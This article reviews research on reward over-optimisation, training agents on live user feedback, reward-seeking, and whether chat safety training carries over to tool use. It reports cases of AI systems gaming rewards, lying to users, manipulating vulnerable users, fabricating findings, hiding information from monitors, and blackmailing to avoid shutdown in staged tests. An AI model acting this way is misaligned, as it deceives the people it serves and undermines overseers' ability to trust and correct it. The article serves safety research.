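| Rating after learning the result (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows why immediate ratings are a poor guide. People liked the two assistants about equally until they found out what they had bought. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, but in a shopping test the model also made more unverified claims and more true but misleading statements.

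The study with people is good evidence that hindsight helps with advice, although it covered only ten shopping scenarios and the training feedback came from a model. The assistants didn't use tools or act for the shopper. Whether a television has 8K is also much easier to simulate than the result of 30 tool calls, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with many stages will need more elaborate simulations. Some harms may never be discovered, such as a booking agent sending a passport number to the wrong hotel. For such an agent, the simulator would need the actual tool calls, because these affect what happens next, but it should not rely on the agent's description of them.

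## What does an agent do when its learned reward is wrong?

When an agent trains on a reward model, each update makes high-scoring behaviour more common, including behaviour that scores well only because the reward model overrates it. The agent still improves for a while. If training continues, the learned reward keeps rising while the quality of the behaviour falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

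### How far is too far?

Measuring over-optimisation with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model with PPO to maximise the score from one of the small models, and treated the large model's score as the true quality.

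Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. If the starting policy has a quality of zero, quality during reinforcement learning follows this curve:

R(d) = d × (α − β ln d)

The constant α sets how quickly quality rises at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink. The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln d, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), where quality reaches its maximum value of β × d.

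The table uses invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.4. It assumes the learned reward rises in proportion to d, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw at larger distances.

| KL divergence | d | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

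A developer who watches only the learned reward sees steady progress down the table, but by the last row the policy is no better than when training began. The policy is best at a divergence of 20, about what results from making every token of a 200-token reply 10% more likely.

Better reward models help a lot. Gao and colleagues found that β falls as the reward model gets larger, while α hardly changes. In the example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a divergence of 20 to 106 and raises the quality there from 1.8 to 3.1. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Surprisingly, a larger policy reached its peak at almost the same divergence as a smaller one.

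Best-of-n sampling follows a different curve, R(d) = d × (α − βd). Its divergence depends only on n, as ln n − (n − 1)/n, so picking the best of 64 answers gives a divergence of about 3.2, and picking the best of 60,000 gives only about 10. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. They warn against comparing divergences between methods, since reinforcement learning diverges far more for the same gain. For a given learned reward, reinforcement learning started worse than best-of-n but reached a higher peak.

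Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall in quality by itself. Suppose the learned reward is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then:

expected gain in quality = gain in learned reward × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and the reward model's error have equal variance, each point of learned reward brings half a point of quality, so quality still rises. It falls only if the errors behave differently, for example by growing as the policy's behavior becomes less like the reward model's training data. A reward model for a booking agent might learn that careful agents confirm the travel dates. Confirming the dates is a good sign of quality until training produces an agent that confirms them on every turn.

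Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods, with quality measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's output. Adding a length correction to the training objective didn't prevent over-optimisation.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

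√min(ln M, K)

Once K exceeds about ln M, further training brings no improvement and risks a decline. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles ln M, which raises the achievable gain by only 41%. The full formula also has a factor for how well comparisons on some prompts carry over to others. The proof treats replies as independent draws from a normal distribution, which real replies are not. But in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

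All of these experiments used single replies. Divergence adds up over the turns of a run, so a total of 20 would allow each token in a 6,000-token booking to become only about 0.3% more likely. It isn't clear whether the safe total grows with the length of the run.

### Training on users' reactions

Developers can keep a reward from going out of date by taking it from people who are using the latest version of the agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor does this with its coding agent, Composer. Developers usually train coding agents in simulated environments. These can simulate a computer very realistically, but users are much harder to simulate, so Cursor also trains Composer on real users.

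Each cycle has four steps:

1. The current version of Composer works for Cursor's users, and the software records how they respond.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens from these interactions into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse.

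The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. At this speed, the data come from the model being updated or a nearly identical one. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Users' reactions are noisy, so each update needs a large batch even when the data are fresh.

Cursor measured the effect with an A/B test, where some users get the new version and others the old one. The test covered Composer 1.5 in Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model for the user.

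| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the first two are small. If they are relative changes, and 10% of users had previously sent a dissatisfied follow-up, 9.7% would do so now. Jackson and colleagues don't report the original rates or margins of error. The shorter delay could also have pleased some users even if the code was no better.

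### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer also learned two ways to score better without doing better work, and both depended on an action that the reward didn't punish.

The first was to make invalid tool calls deliberately, which Composer learned to do on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any example that contained an invalid tool call, so these examples brought neither reward nor penalty. Suppose the reward is +1 for a success and −1 for a failure. On a task where the agent succeeds 20% of the time, the average reward for a real attempt is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, which is worse than the 0 for an invalid call. The same is true of any task where the chance of success is below 50%. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

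The second was to ask questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on its edits, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. If a user has a 40% chance of liking an edit, the edit earns 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average under the same scoring, while a question earns zero. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. The incentive should reverse when the request is clear, but a quirk in the reward function prevented this. Composer edited less and less until Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

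Cursor's reward overvalued clarifying questions, whereas judges of single replies tend to undervalue them. A developer who corrected for the judges' mistake by rewarding every question would probably end up with Cursor's problem. A question's value depends on whether the answer improves the later work, and neither Cursor's reward nor the judges' ratings measured that.

### Do real users expose cheating?

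Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is a bigger risk with real users than in simulation, but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and there may be nothing to compare that score with. Real users want their code to work and object when it doesn't, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that helps Cursor improve its training.

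The argument assumes that the reward captures what users want, and Cursor's two failures show how easily it may not. The broken tool calls presumably annoyed users, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so the annoyance couldn't lower the reward. Cursor discovered that the agent was asking too many questions only by looking at a different number, the editing rate.

Users also have to notice that something is wrong. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests cases in which they don't. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model with safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. After each round, they collected new conversations with the updated model and trained on those, much as Cursor does.

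In one of their four settings, a user asks for help with a booking and the booking tool returns an error. The user can't see the tool calls and tends to give a bad rating if the agent mentions the error. The agent learned three ways to avoid the bad rating:

- It lied that the booking had succeeded.
- It tried to put the user off the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in that weather.
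- It carried on as if it had never tried to book, perhaps by asking for more details.

In the other settings, the model learned within a few rounds of training to agree with extreme political views, play down the risks of harmful actions and encourage users who wanted to do something dangerous.

At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. That is unrealistic, particularly for users discussing personal problems, since many people would rather hear a difficult truth. The team therefore repeated the experiment on personal problems with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while giving the others appropriate advice.

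Averages would hardly reveal this, because these users make up only 2% of the total and don't complain. They give good ratings, so the manipulation would look like an improvement in an A/B test. The manipulative models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

Real training may well not go this badly, because language models simulated all the users and their ratings. The descriptions of vulnerable users also implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to identify than they would be in most real conversations. Williams and colleagues call the set-up for advice on harmful actions unrealistic too. But the booking result doesn't depend on gullible users, because no user could see the error and object to it.

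Cursor's argument is therefore more convincing for code than for bookings. A programmer can read an edit and run it, and Composer usually gets feedback within an hour. A traveller may not discover that a confirmation is false until they reach the airport, long after rating the conversation. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on Composer to become less frequent as its tasks get longer, but clearer because users will judge a complete result. Clearer feedback should help with mistakes that show up in the result, but not with ones that take months to cause trouble.

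### Does training teach a model to please its grader?

Composer's broken tool calls don't show whether the model represented the reward. Training may have just strengthened a habit that scored well. More worryingly, a model might learn to work out what its grader rewards, whatever the task, and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking with two examples. In a well-known case of reward hacking, a boat in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points. The boat wasn't reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. In the second example, a coding model could cheat on its tests but doesn't, because a grader would probably catch it. This model is reward-seeking without reward hacking, and its behaviour is fine as long as it expects a competent grader.

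Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader rewards what users want, because a model that serves the grader then behaves exactly like one that serves users. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by changing what the model had learned about its grader, rather than just describing the grader's preferences in the prompt, because a capable model may disbelieve the description or treat it as a test.

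They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents state that the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in Python) while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents state the reverse. The team then gave both copies the same coding tasks and calculated:

grader gap = comprehension rate if the grader prefers them − comprehension rate if the grader prefers loops

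A positive gap means the model follows the grader over the user. If the documents had only made comprehensions more familiar, both copies would use them more, and the gap would stay near zero.

The team applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during the run. It changed comparatively little when the documents described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved.

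Another experiment tested honesty. The agent had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. This time the documents described a disagreement between the grader and OpenAI's leadership, in which one preferred a finished task and the other preferred honesty. The table shows how often the agent broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents: grader rewards finishing | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap |
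|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version would keep its promise, but mostly when the documents had taught it that the grader rewarded honesty.

To check the measure, the team applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained in reward hacking had an average gap of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed far less in a similar version of Kimi K2.5. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, also describes a case in which a user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

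This is good evidence that one long run of reinforcement learning made a model more sensitive to its grader, but it is less clear how far the finding extends. The trend was stronger on some tests than others, and the documents described graders of tasks with checkable results, not reward models that predict human preferences. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no increase in sensitivity. That was a course project on a different model, so it doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning won't always have this effect.

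Researchers have also begun to predict which behaviours will spread during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a simple formula for GRPO. If a behaviour appears in a share p of runs and has an average advantage of Ā, each batch strengthens it in proportion to:

p × Ā

A behaviour that appears in half of all runs and has a small advantage of 0.1 gets a push of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A behaviour that appears in 1% of runs and has a large advantage of 2 gets a push of only 0.01 × 2 = 0.02, but this push grows as the behaviour becomes more common. A rare behaviour that a developer misses in tests before reinforcement learning can therefore be widespread afterwards.

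Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. In the toy model presented in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. If training covers 100 kinds of task equally, a trick that works on only one kind can be reinforced in only 1% of the training, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced in all of it.

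However, trying to do what the user asked is also a general strategy, so variety alone doesn't favour reward-seeking over it. Reward-seeking has the advantage on tasks where the grader rewards something the user didn't want. The outcome should therefore depend on how often graders make such mistakes and on which habit was more common when training began.

### Defences and what they cost

The oldest defence is to collect fresh labels on the latest policy's behaviour, which stopped the endless rallies in Pong. Fresh labels may also avoid the slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found, since their proof assumes that nobody uses information about the replies' quality to choose which pairs to compare. Fresh labels, by contrast, cover behaviour that the policy has already found to score highly. Collecting them usually takes people's time. Cursor gets its labels from ordinary use, but its two failures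 arose even though the feedback was only hours old. Fresh labels correct an out-of-date reward model, but they don't fix a rule that ignores broken tool calls.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy can drift from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping training early. True quality at any given KL divergence from the starting point was the same with or without the penalty, although they caution that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty restrains good changes as well as bad ones.

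The KL penalty is also a weak defence against behaviour aimed at a few users. Suppose the starting model would lie to a vulnerable user 1% of the time and the trained model always does. That adds ln 100 (about 4.6) to the divergence in those conversations. If those conversations are 2% of the total, the average divergence rises by only 0.09. With a β of 0.05, the penalty in each of them is 0.23 points, so lying still scores higher than telling the truth if the user would prefer the lie 56% of the time.

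Monitoring can catch problems the reward misses. At Cursor, people saw the editing rate fall and changed the reward. Making the monitor part of the reward is riskier. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that penalising the runs a monitor flagged taught models to cheat in ways it missed. They therefore propose confining what a model learns from flagged runs to a removable set of weights. Williams and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data. The filter helped somewhat, but in some cases the trained model became manipulative in subtler ways. Mixing in ordinary safety training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests, which could mislead a developer.

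Asking the judge a different question can make cheating harder. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained an agent to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When a judge scored how concerning its findings were, the agent learned to make up alarming ones. When the reward depended on whether it found a planted behaviour, it learned to state conclusions it hadn't established. Having the judge compare two investigations of the same model was more robust, but the agent still needed practice on harmless models to avoid raising too many false alarms.

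### MONA: approval without outcomes

The other defences try to improve the reward or limit how hard training pursues it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, instead remove the agent's incentive to set up a reward that arrives later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. With MONA, it gets credit only for:

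reward for this step + overseer's approval of this step

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, so the agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance. The overseer must not base the approval on what happened afterwards.

In one experiment, a language model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. The reward for the tests depends on whether they are correct, but not on how much they cover. Suppose the rewards are as follows:

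| Tests | Reward for correct tests | Approval | Later reward for code | Ordinary total | MONA's total for the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Thorough | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Ordinary training counts the overseer's approval, but it still favours the easy tests because they make the later reward easier to earn. MONA leaves out that later reward, so it favours the thorough tests.

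The real experiment had a similar result. With ordinary training, Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to write tests that all had the same correct output and easily passed them. It earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model earned less reward but wrote better code.

Farquhar and colleagues tried two other settings. In one, a model reviewing loan applications learned, under ordinary training, to hide the applicant's nationality in its notes where a monitor wouldn't detect it. In the other, a simple agent on a grid learned to block a camera to collect the same reward twice. MONA prevented both behaviors. However, the team designed all three settings to bring out this kind of cheating, and the language-model tasks had only two steps each. The results show that MONA can work, but not how it would perform over 30 turns of real tool use.

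An agent trained with MONA also won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't recognise it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. An ordinary overseer would not have approved it. Clarifying questions raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since the agent will learn to ask one only if the overseer expects the answer to be useful.

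MONA's ban on using outcomes conflicts with hindsight feedback and Cursor's method, which both rely on seeing what happened. Hindsight feedback makes more sense when the agent can't easily fake the result, such as whether a television has 8K. If the agent can influence how someone will later judge its work, as when it writes its own tests, MONA makes more sense.

MONA doesn't help when a single bad action earns a high reward, as happened in most of the failures in Composer and the simulated booking agent. A broken tool call, an evasive question and a false confirmation each earned their reward immediately. An overseer who could see the failed booking would presumably refuse to approve the false confirmation, but an ordinary reward from the same overseer would discourage it too. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, because they think the risks from incomprehensible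 plans are still limited and the method may make agents less capable. They developed it for future agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

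## Does preference training in chat carry over to tool use?

Most human preference data for language models comes from chat, where a labeller compares two written replies and sees no actions. Suppose training on this data has taught a hotel's assistant to refuse when a caller asks for another guest's home address. If the hotel then connects the assistant to its guest database, the assistant must also refrain from searching for the address, though no labeller judged any search commands.

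Preference training in chat might well carry over to tool use, because the same network writes the messages and the tool calls, and whatever it learned about privacy in chat is available for both. But preference training directly changes only the probability of certain words after certain kinds of prompt. Tool calls open with different tokens from chat refusals, which typically start with something like "I can't", and the prompt now includes a list of tools that was missing during training.

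### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests each, both in plain chat and with tools for tasks such as placing a trade, retrieving a patient's record or changing a student's grade. A program checked every tool call for forbidden actions, for example asking for protected health data or leaving a required approval blank. The main measure is:

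gap = harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call / all harmful requests refused in chat

The last column of the table follows from each model's overall rate of unsafe calls.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call after a refusal in chat (the gap) | Unsafe call after no refusal in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
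| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

In all five models, unsafe calls were less common on requests that the model refused in chat. This suggests that some of the preference training carries over to tool use, although the refused requests may have been the more obviously harmful ones. Llama's rate of unsafe calls on requests it refused was about half its rate on those it did not, while the difference for Qwen was small enough to be chance.

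Command R has the smallest gap mainly because it seldom uses tools. It made a call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Size doesn't predict the gap, since the 70-billion-parameter Llama has a larger gap than two much smaller models. Adding a safety reminder to the models' instructions reduced the gap in all five, from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

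These models date from 2025 or earlier and are weak by the standards of late 2026. The tool versions of the requests also named specific tools, so the different wording may explain part of the gap. The test covered only single tool calls that nobody executed, so it doesn't show what would happen over a long agent run.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found a similar problem in six larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They looked for conversations in which the model makes a forbidden tool call and then tells the user that it can't help. Even when the models were told to check authorisation before using any tool, this happened 219 times, or in about 5% of conversations. Most of the requests were attempts to trick the model, so the rate for ordinary users would probably be lower. In some cases the model may have looked something up before refusing, which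 is less serious than acting on it but still exposes private records.

Without that instruction, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of conversations, compared with 21% to 33% for the other models. Claude used no tools in 74% of all conversations. In conversations where the models used a tool, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools. However, making no call is also the right response to a harmful request, so these figures can't fully separate caution from good judgement.

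Models' words and choices can differ even without tools. *Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025) compares models' stated opinions with the actions they choose in described situations, and reports that alignment training made the two less consistent.

### Harmless practice can weaken refusals

The gap can also widen after chat training, when developers train the model to be a better agent. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained chat models to imitate recordings of harmless web browsing or coding tasks, then tested them on both ordinary and harmful tasks.

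| Model and training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks carried out | Harmful tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2% → 22% | 24% → 62% | 32% → 8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3% → 7% | 14% → 57% | 3% → 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41% → 70% | 30% → 42% | 40% → 37% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 51% → 84% | 50% → 78% | 20% → 3% |

Agents completed more harmful tasks partly because they had become more competent, since an agent that can hardly use a website can't do much harm on one. Qwen is the clearest example: it carried out far more harmful web tasks even though it also refused more of them. But competence can't explain why Llama and Gemini refused much less often.

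Chat training seems to have tied much of Llama's refusal to the opening of its reply, where a little extra training on harmless tasks could overwrite it. Before that extra training, every refusal on the harmful web tasks began with "I cannot". Afterwards, the model put most of its probability on words that start an action. When Hahm and colleagues forced the trained agent's replies to begin with "I can't", it refused every harmful web task, but its success on ordinary web tasks fell from 22% to 10%.

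### Anthropic's explanation for Claude 4

Anthropic had a more serious version of the problem with Claude 4. In staged tests, the model acted as an agent in a fictional company, where it could read emails revealing that an engineer was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude sometimes resorted to blackmail. In other tests, it had the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

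Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations:

1. Anthropic's safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other training, such as training for capabilities.
3. The safety training had left a gap, and the model fell back on what it had learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs.

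They think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of the data meant to make Claude 4 helpful, honest and harmless consisted of ordinary RLHF chats without tool use. That was enough for models that people mostly used for chat. In a sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the instructions called it by another name, as we would expect if training had tied good behaviour to the character of Claude in a chat.

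The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues point out that misconduct kept falling during reinforcement learning, but they used tasks chosen to teach harmlessness. Their result therefore doesn't show what training for capabilities would do, and Hahm and colleagues found that such training can do damage.

### Good conduct and good reasons

The team then tried to fix the problem with further training, mostly of Claude Sonnet 4. They first had Claude generate thousands of scenarios like the tests, in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the agent behaved well and trained the model to imitate them.

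This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%, even though every example showed an agent turning down a very similar temptation. Choosing the transcripts with Anthropic's preference model, the reward model from its RLHF training, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues believe that this model, like Claude, had a poor sense of appropriate behaviour in such situations. If so, more RLHF on agent tasks with the same reward model would not have solved the problem.

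*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) gives a similar result for Llama 3.3 70B. Training on synthetic tool-use runs raised the model's rate of leaking information in a staged test from 4.6% to about 24%. Removing the harmful actions from the training data made no meaningful difference.

Anthropic's next set of examples worked much better. While generating them, the team told Claude to think carefully about its ethical obligations, then removed this instruction before training. The agent behaved well in both sets, but in the new one it was more likely to explain why. In a transcript from the earlier set, an agent competing with a rival AI system mostly analyses the contest and says briefly that it won't commit sabotage. In a transcript from the new set, an agent facing a similar choice works through its duty not to falsify records, criticises the unfair test it faces, and decides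 to object through proper channels.

| Examples added to training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the staged tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Agents behaving well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Agents behaving well and giving good reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, in a larger set | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chat advice to people facing dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |
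| Chat advice without the final rewrite | not reported | 19% |

The most important result on carry-over comes from the chat advice examples. In these, the user faces the dilemma, and Claude only gives advice, without using tools. In one, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be able to cut off more of the network without human approval. Claude discusses the risks, suggests faster ways to get approval, and says that the people responsible for the grid should set the limit. This small set worked as well as agent examples with 28 times as much text, and did better on a broader test of alignment.

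So chat training can carry over to tool use, and a lack of tool data can't fully explain Claude 4's failures. The results depended heavily on the quality of the replies. To produce the final examples, Claude reread each reply alongside the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave) and rewrote the reply to match it more closely. Without this step, misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no added examples.

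These experiments used imitation rather than preference training because imitation is quicker to test. Kutasov and colleagues report that using the same prompts in reinforcement learning has had similar effects, but they don't give separate figures. The chat advice results therefore show that what a model learns in chat can govern its actions, but not that it would learn the same lessons from ordinary comparisons of chat replies.

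### Tools that the model never needs

A separate experiment came closer to testing the effect of format. The team added tool descriptions and longer, more varied instructions to reinforcement learning tasks in which a user makes a harmful request in chat. The requests stayed the same, and the tools were never useful for answering them. Mixing these tasks with the originals made misconduct in the staged tests fall faster.

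Kutasov and colleagues call this gain "small but significant" in their results but substantial in their introduction. Because they changed the instructions as well as adding tools, the tools may not account for the whole gain. Even so, a developer who already has a large collection of chat tasks can make this change easily. A model trained to refuse harmful requests both with and without tools is less likely to follow different rules when it is given a list of tools.

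### Comparing whole runs for safety

A more direct approach is to collect preferences on what the agent does. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) presents MOSAIC, which trains agents on comparisons of complete tool-using runs. A language model, rather than a person, judges which run is better.

At each turn the agent makes a plan, may write out a safety check, and then calls a tool, gives its final answer or refuses. Refusing is itself a tool, which ends the run and requires a reason. For each training task:

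1. The agent makes four attempts.
2. The judge reads every pair of attempts, six in all, and picks the safer and more appropriate one or calls a tie.
3. Each attempt scores 1 for a win and 0.5 for a tie, so its total lies between 0 and 3.
4. The system adds a reward for correct formatting, subtracts a penalty for long turns, and trains the agent with GRPO.

Suppose the hotel assistant attempts a request four times. One attempt beats all the others, two tie with each other, and one loses to all. Their scores are 3, 1.5, 1.5 and 0, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 if formatting and length are equal. A judge that only labelled each attempt "appropriate" or "inappropriate" might have approved all four, in which case the agent would have learned nothing from them.

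Agarwal and colleagues trained four open models and tested them on tasks and tools that weren't in the training data.

| Model | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 84% → 79% |

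Qwen2.5 made the clearest gain in safety. Its harm score, which measures how far it got with harmful tasks, halved from 0.18 to 0.09. In a separate privacy test, it leaked sensitive information in 26% of runs, down from 32%, and was slightly more helpful. Its task completion rate fell, probably by chance, since it averaged 92% across six repeats of the training.

Training had drawbacks for the other models. Three of the four refused more harmless tasks afterward, with the largest increase in Qwen3-4B. Phi-4, which had refused 43% of harmless tasks before training, became far more useful but less safe. It fell for malicious instructions hidden in tool results 39% of the time, up from 28%. Training an agent on safety comparisons between runs may not make it safer, because the judge also rewards appropriate help.

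It is also hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from preferences. Qwen2.5 refused only 59% of harmful tasks when trained without the separate safety check. When simple labels replaced the comparisons, it refused 79%, which is within the 75% to 94% range of the six repeats. The comparisons had a clearer advantage against hidden instructions, which succeeded 33% of the time with comparisons and 44% with labels.

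Adding the safety check and the refusal tool to GPT-4o, without any training, cut its harm score from 0.31 to 0.07, but also made it refuse 19% of harmless tasks, up from none. MOSAIC therefore supports giving an agent a clear way to stop, as well as training it when to stop. It doesn't directly test whether chat data is worse, which would require comparing preferences on tool-using runs with the same number of preferences on chats. The judge is also a weak point, since many reward models are poor at judging refusals.

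### Finding a safe way to finish

When an agent meets a hazard, it should often work around it rather than refuse the task. If a booking agent lands on a fake airline website, the traveller wants it to find the real one and buy the ticket. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Kang, Yin and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a computer-use agent on three kinds of recorded run: ordinary tasks, harmful tasks that the agent refuses, and ordinary tasks with a hazard that the agent avoids before carrying on.

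Training for task success alone didn't make the agent reliably safe. When trained on all three kinds of run, it avoided harm in 66.3% of cases on a safety benchmark and completed 49.7% of tasks on a separate test of ability. The refusals produced most of the safety gain, while the runs with avoidable hazards helped the agent stay useful.

Kang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning with a reward only for completing tasks. Task success rose to 54.2%, and the agent still avoided harm in 64.3% of cases. This is more encouraging than the damage Hahm and colleagues saw, perhaps because Kang's agent had learned about safety in the same environment where it later practised. The agent learned safety by imitation, so the experiment doesn't test whether the effects of preference training would last equally well.

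### What decides whether the lesson carries over

The best evidence comes from Anthropic's two versions of the chat advice, which had the same format and the same kinds of dilemma. One left misconduct at 19%, while the other reduced it to about 1%. Chat training is therefore more likely to affect actions when it teaches a reason that applies to both chat and tool use, such as why a person should approve a risky step. A refusal learned mainly as an opening phrase helps much less when the model is choosing a tool.

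However, the chat advice and the staged tests involved similar situations, despite their different formats. Anthropic designed the advice around users who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or avoiding oversight, and the agent faces the same temptation in the tests. The experiment shows that training on advice can change how an agent acts when the subject is similar. It provides less evidence that general training in good chat replies would prevent misconduct nobody had thought of.

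Training a model on the reasons for good behaviour doesn't always carry over to tool use, either. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, including why they rejected the alternative. After reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning, the model did no better on agent tests than one trained without the documents. Anthropic had more success with documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The projects used different models and documents, and OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, so it is unclear which difference mattered.

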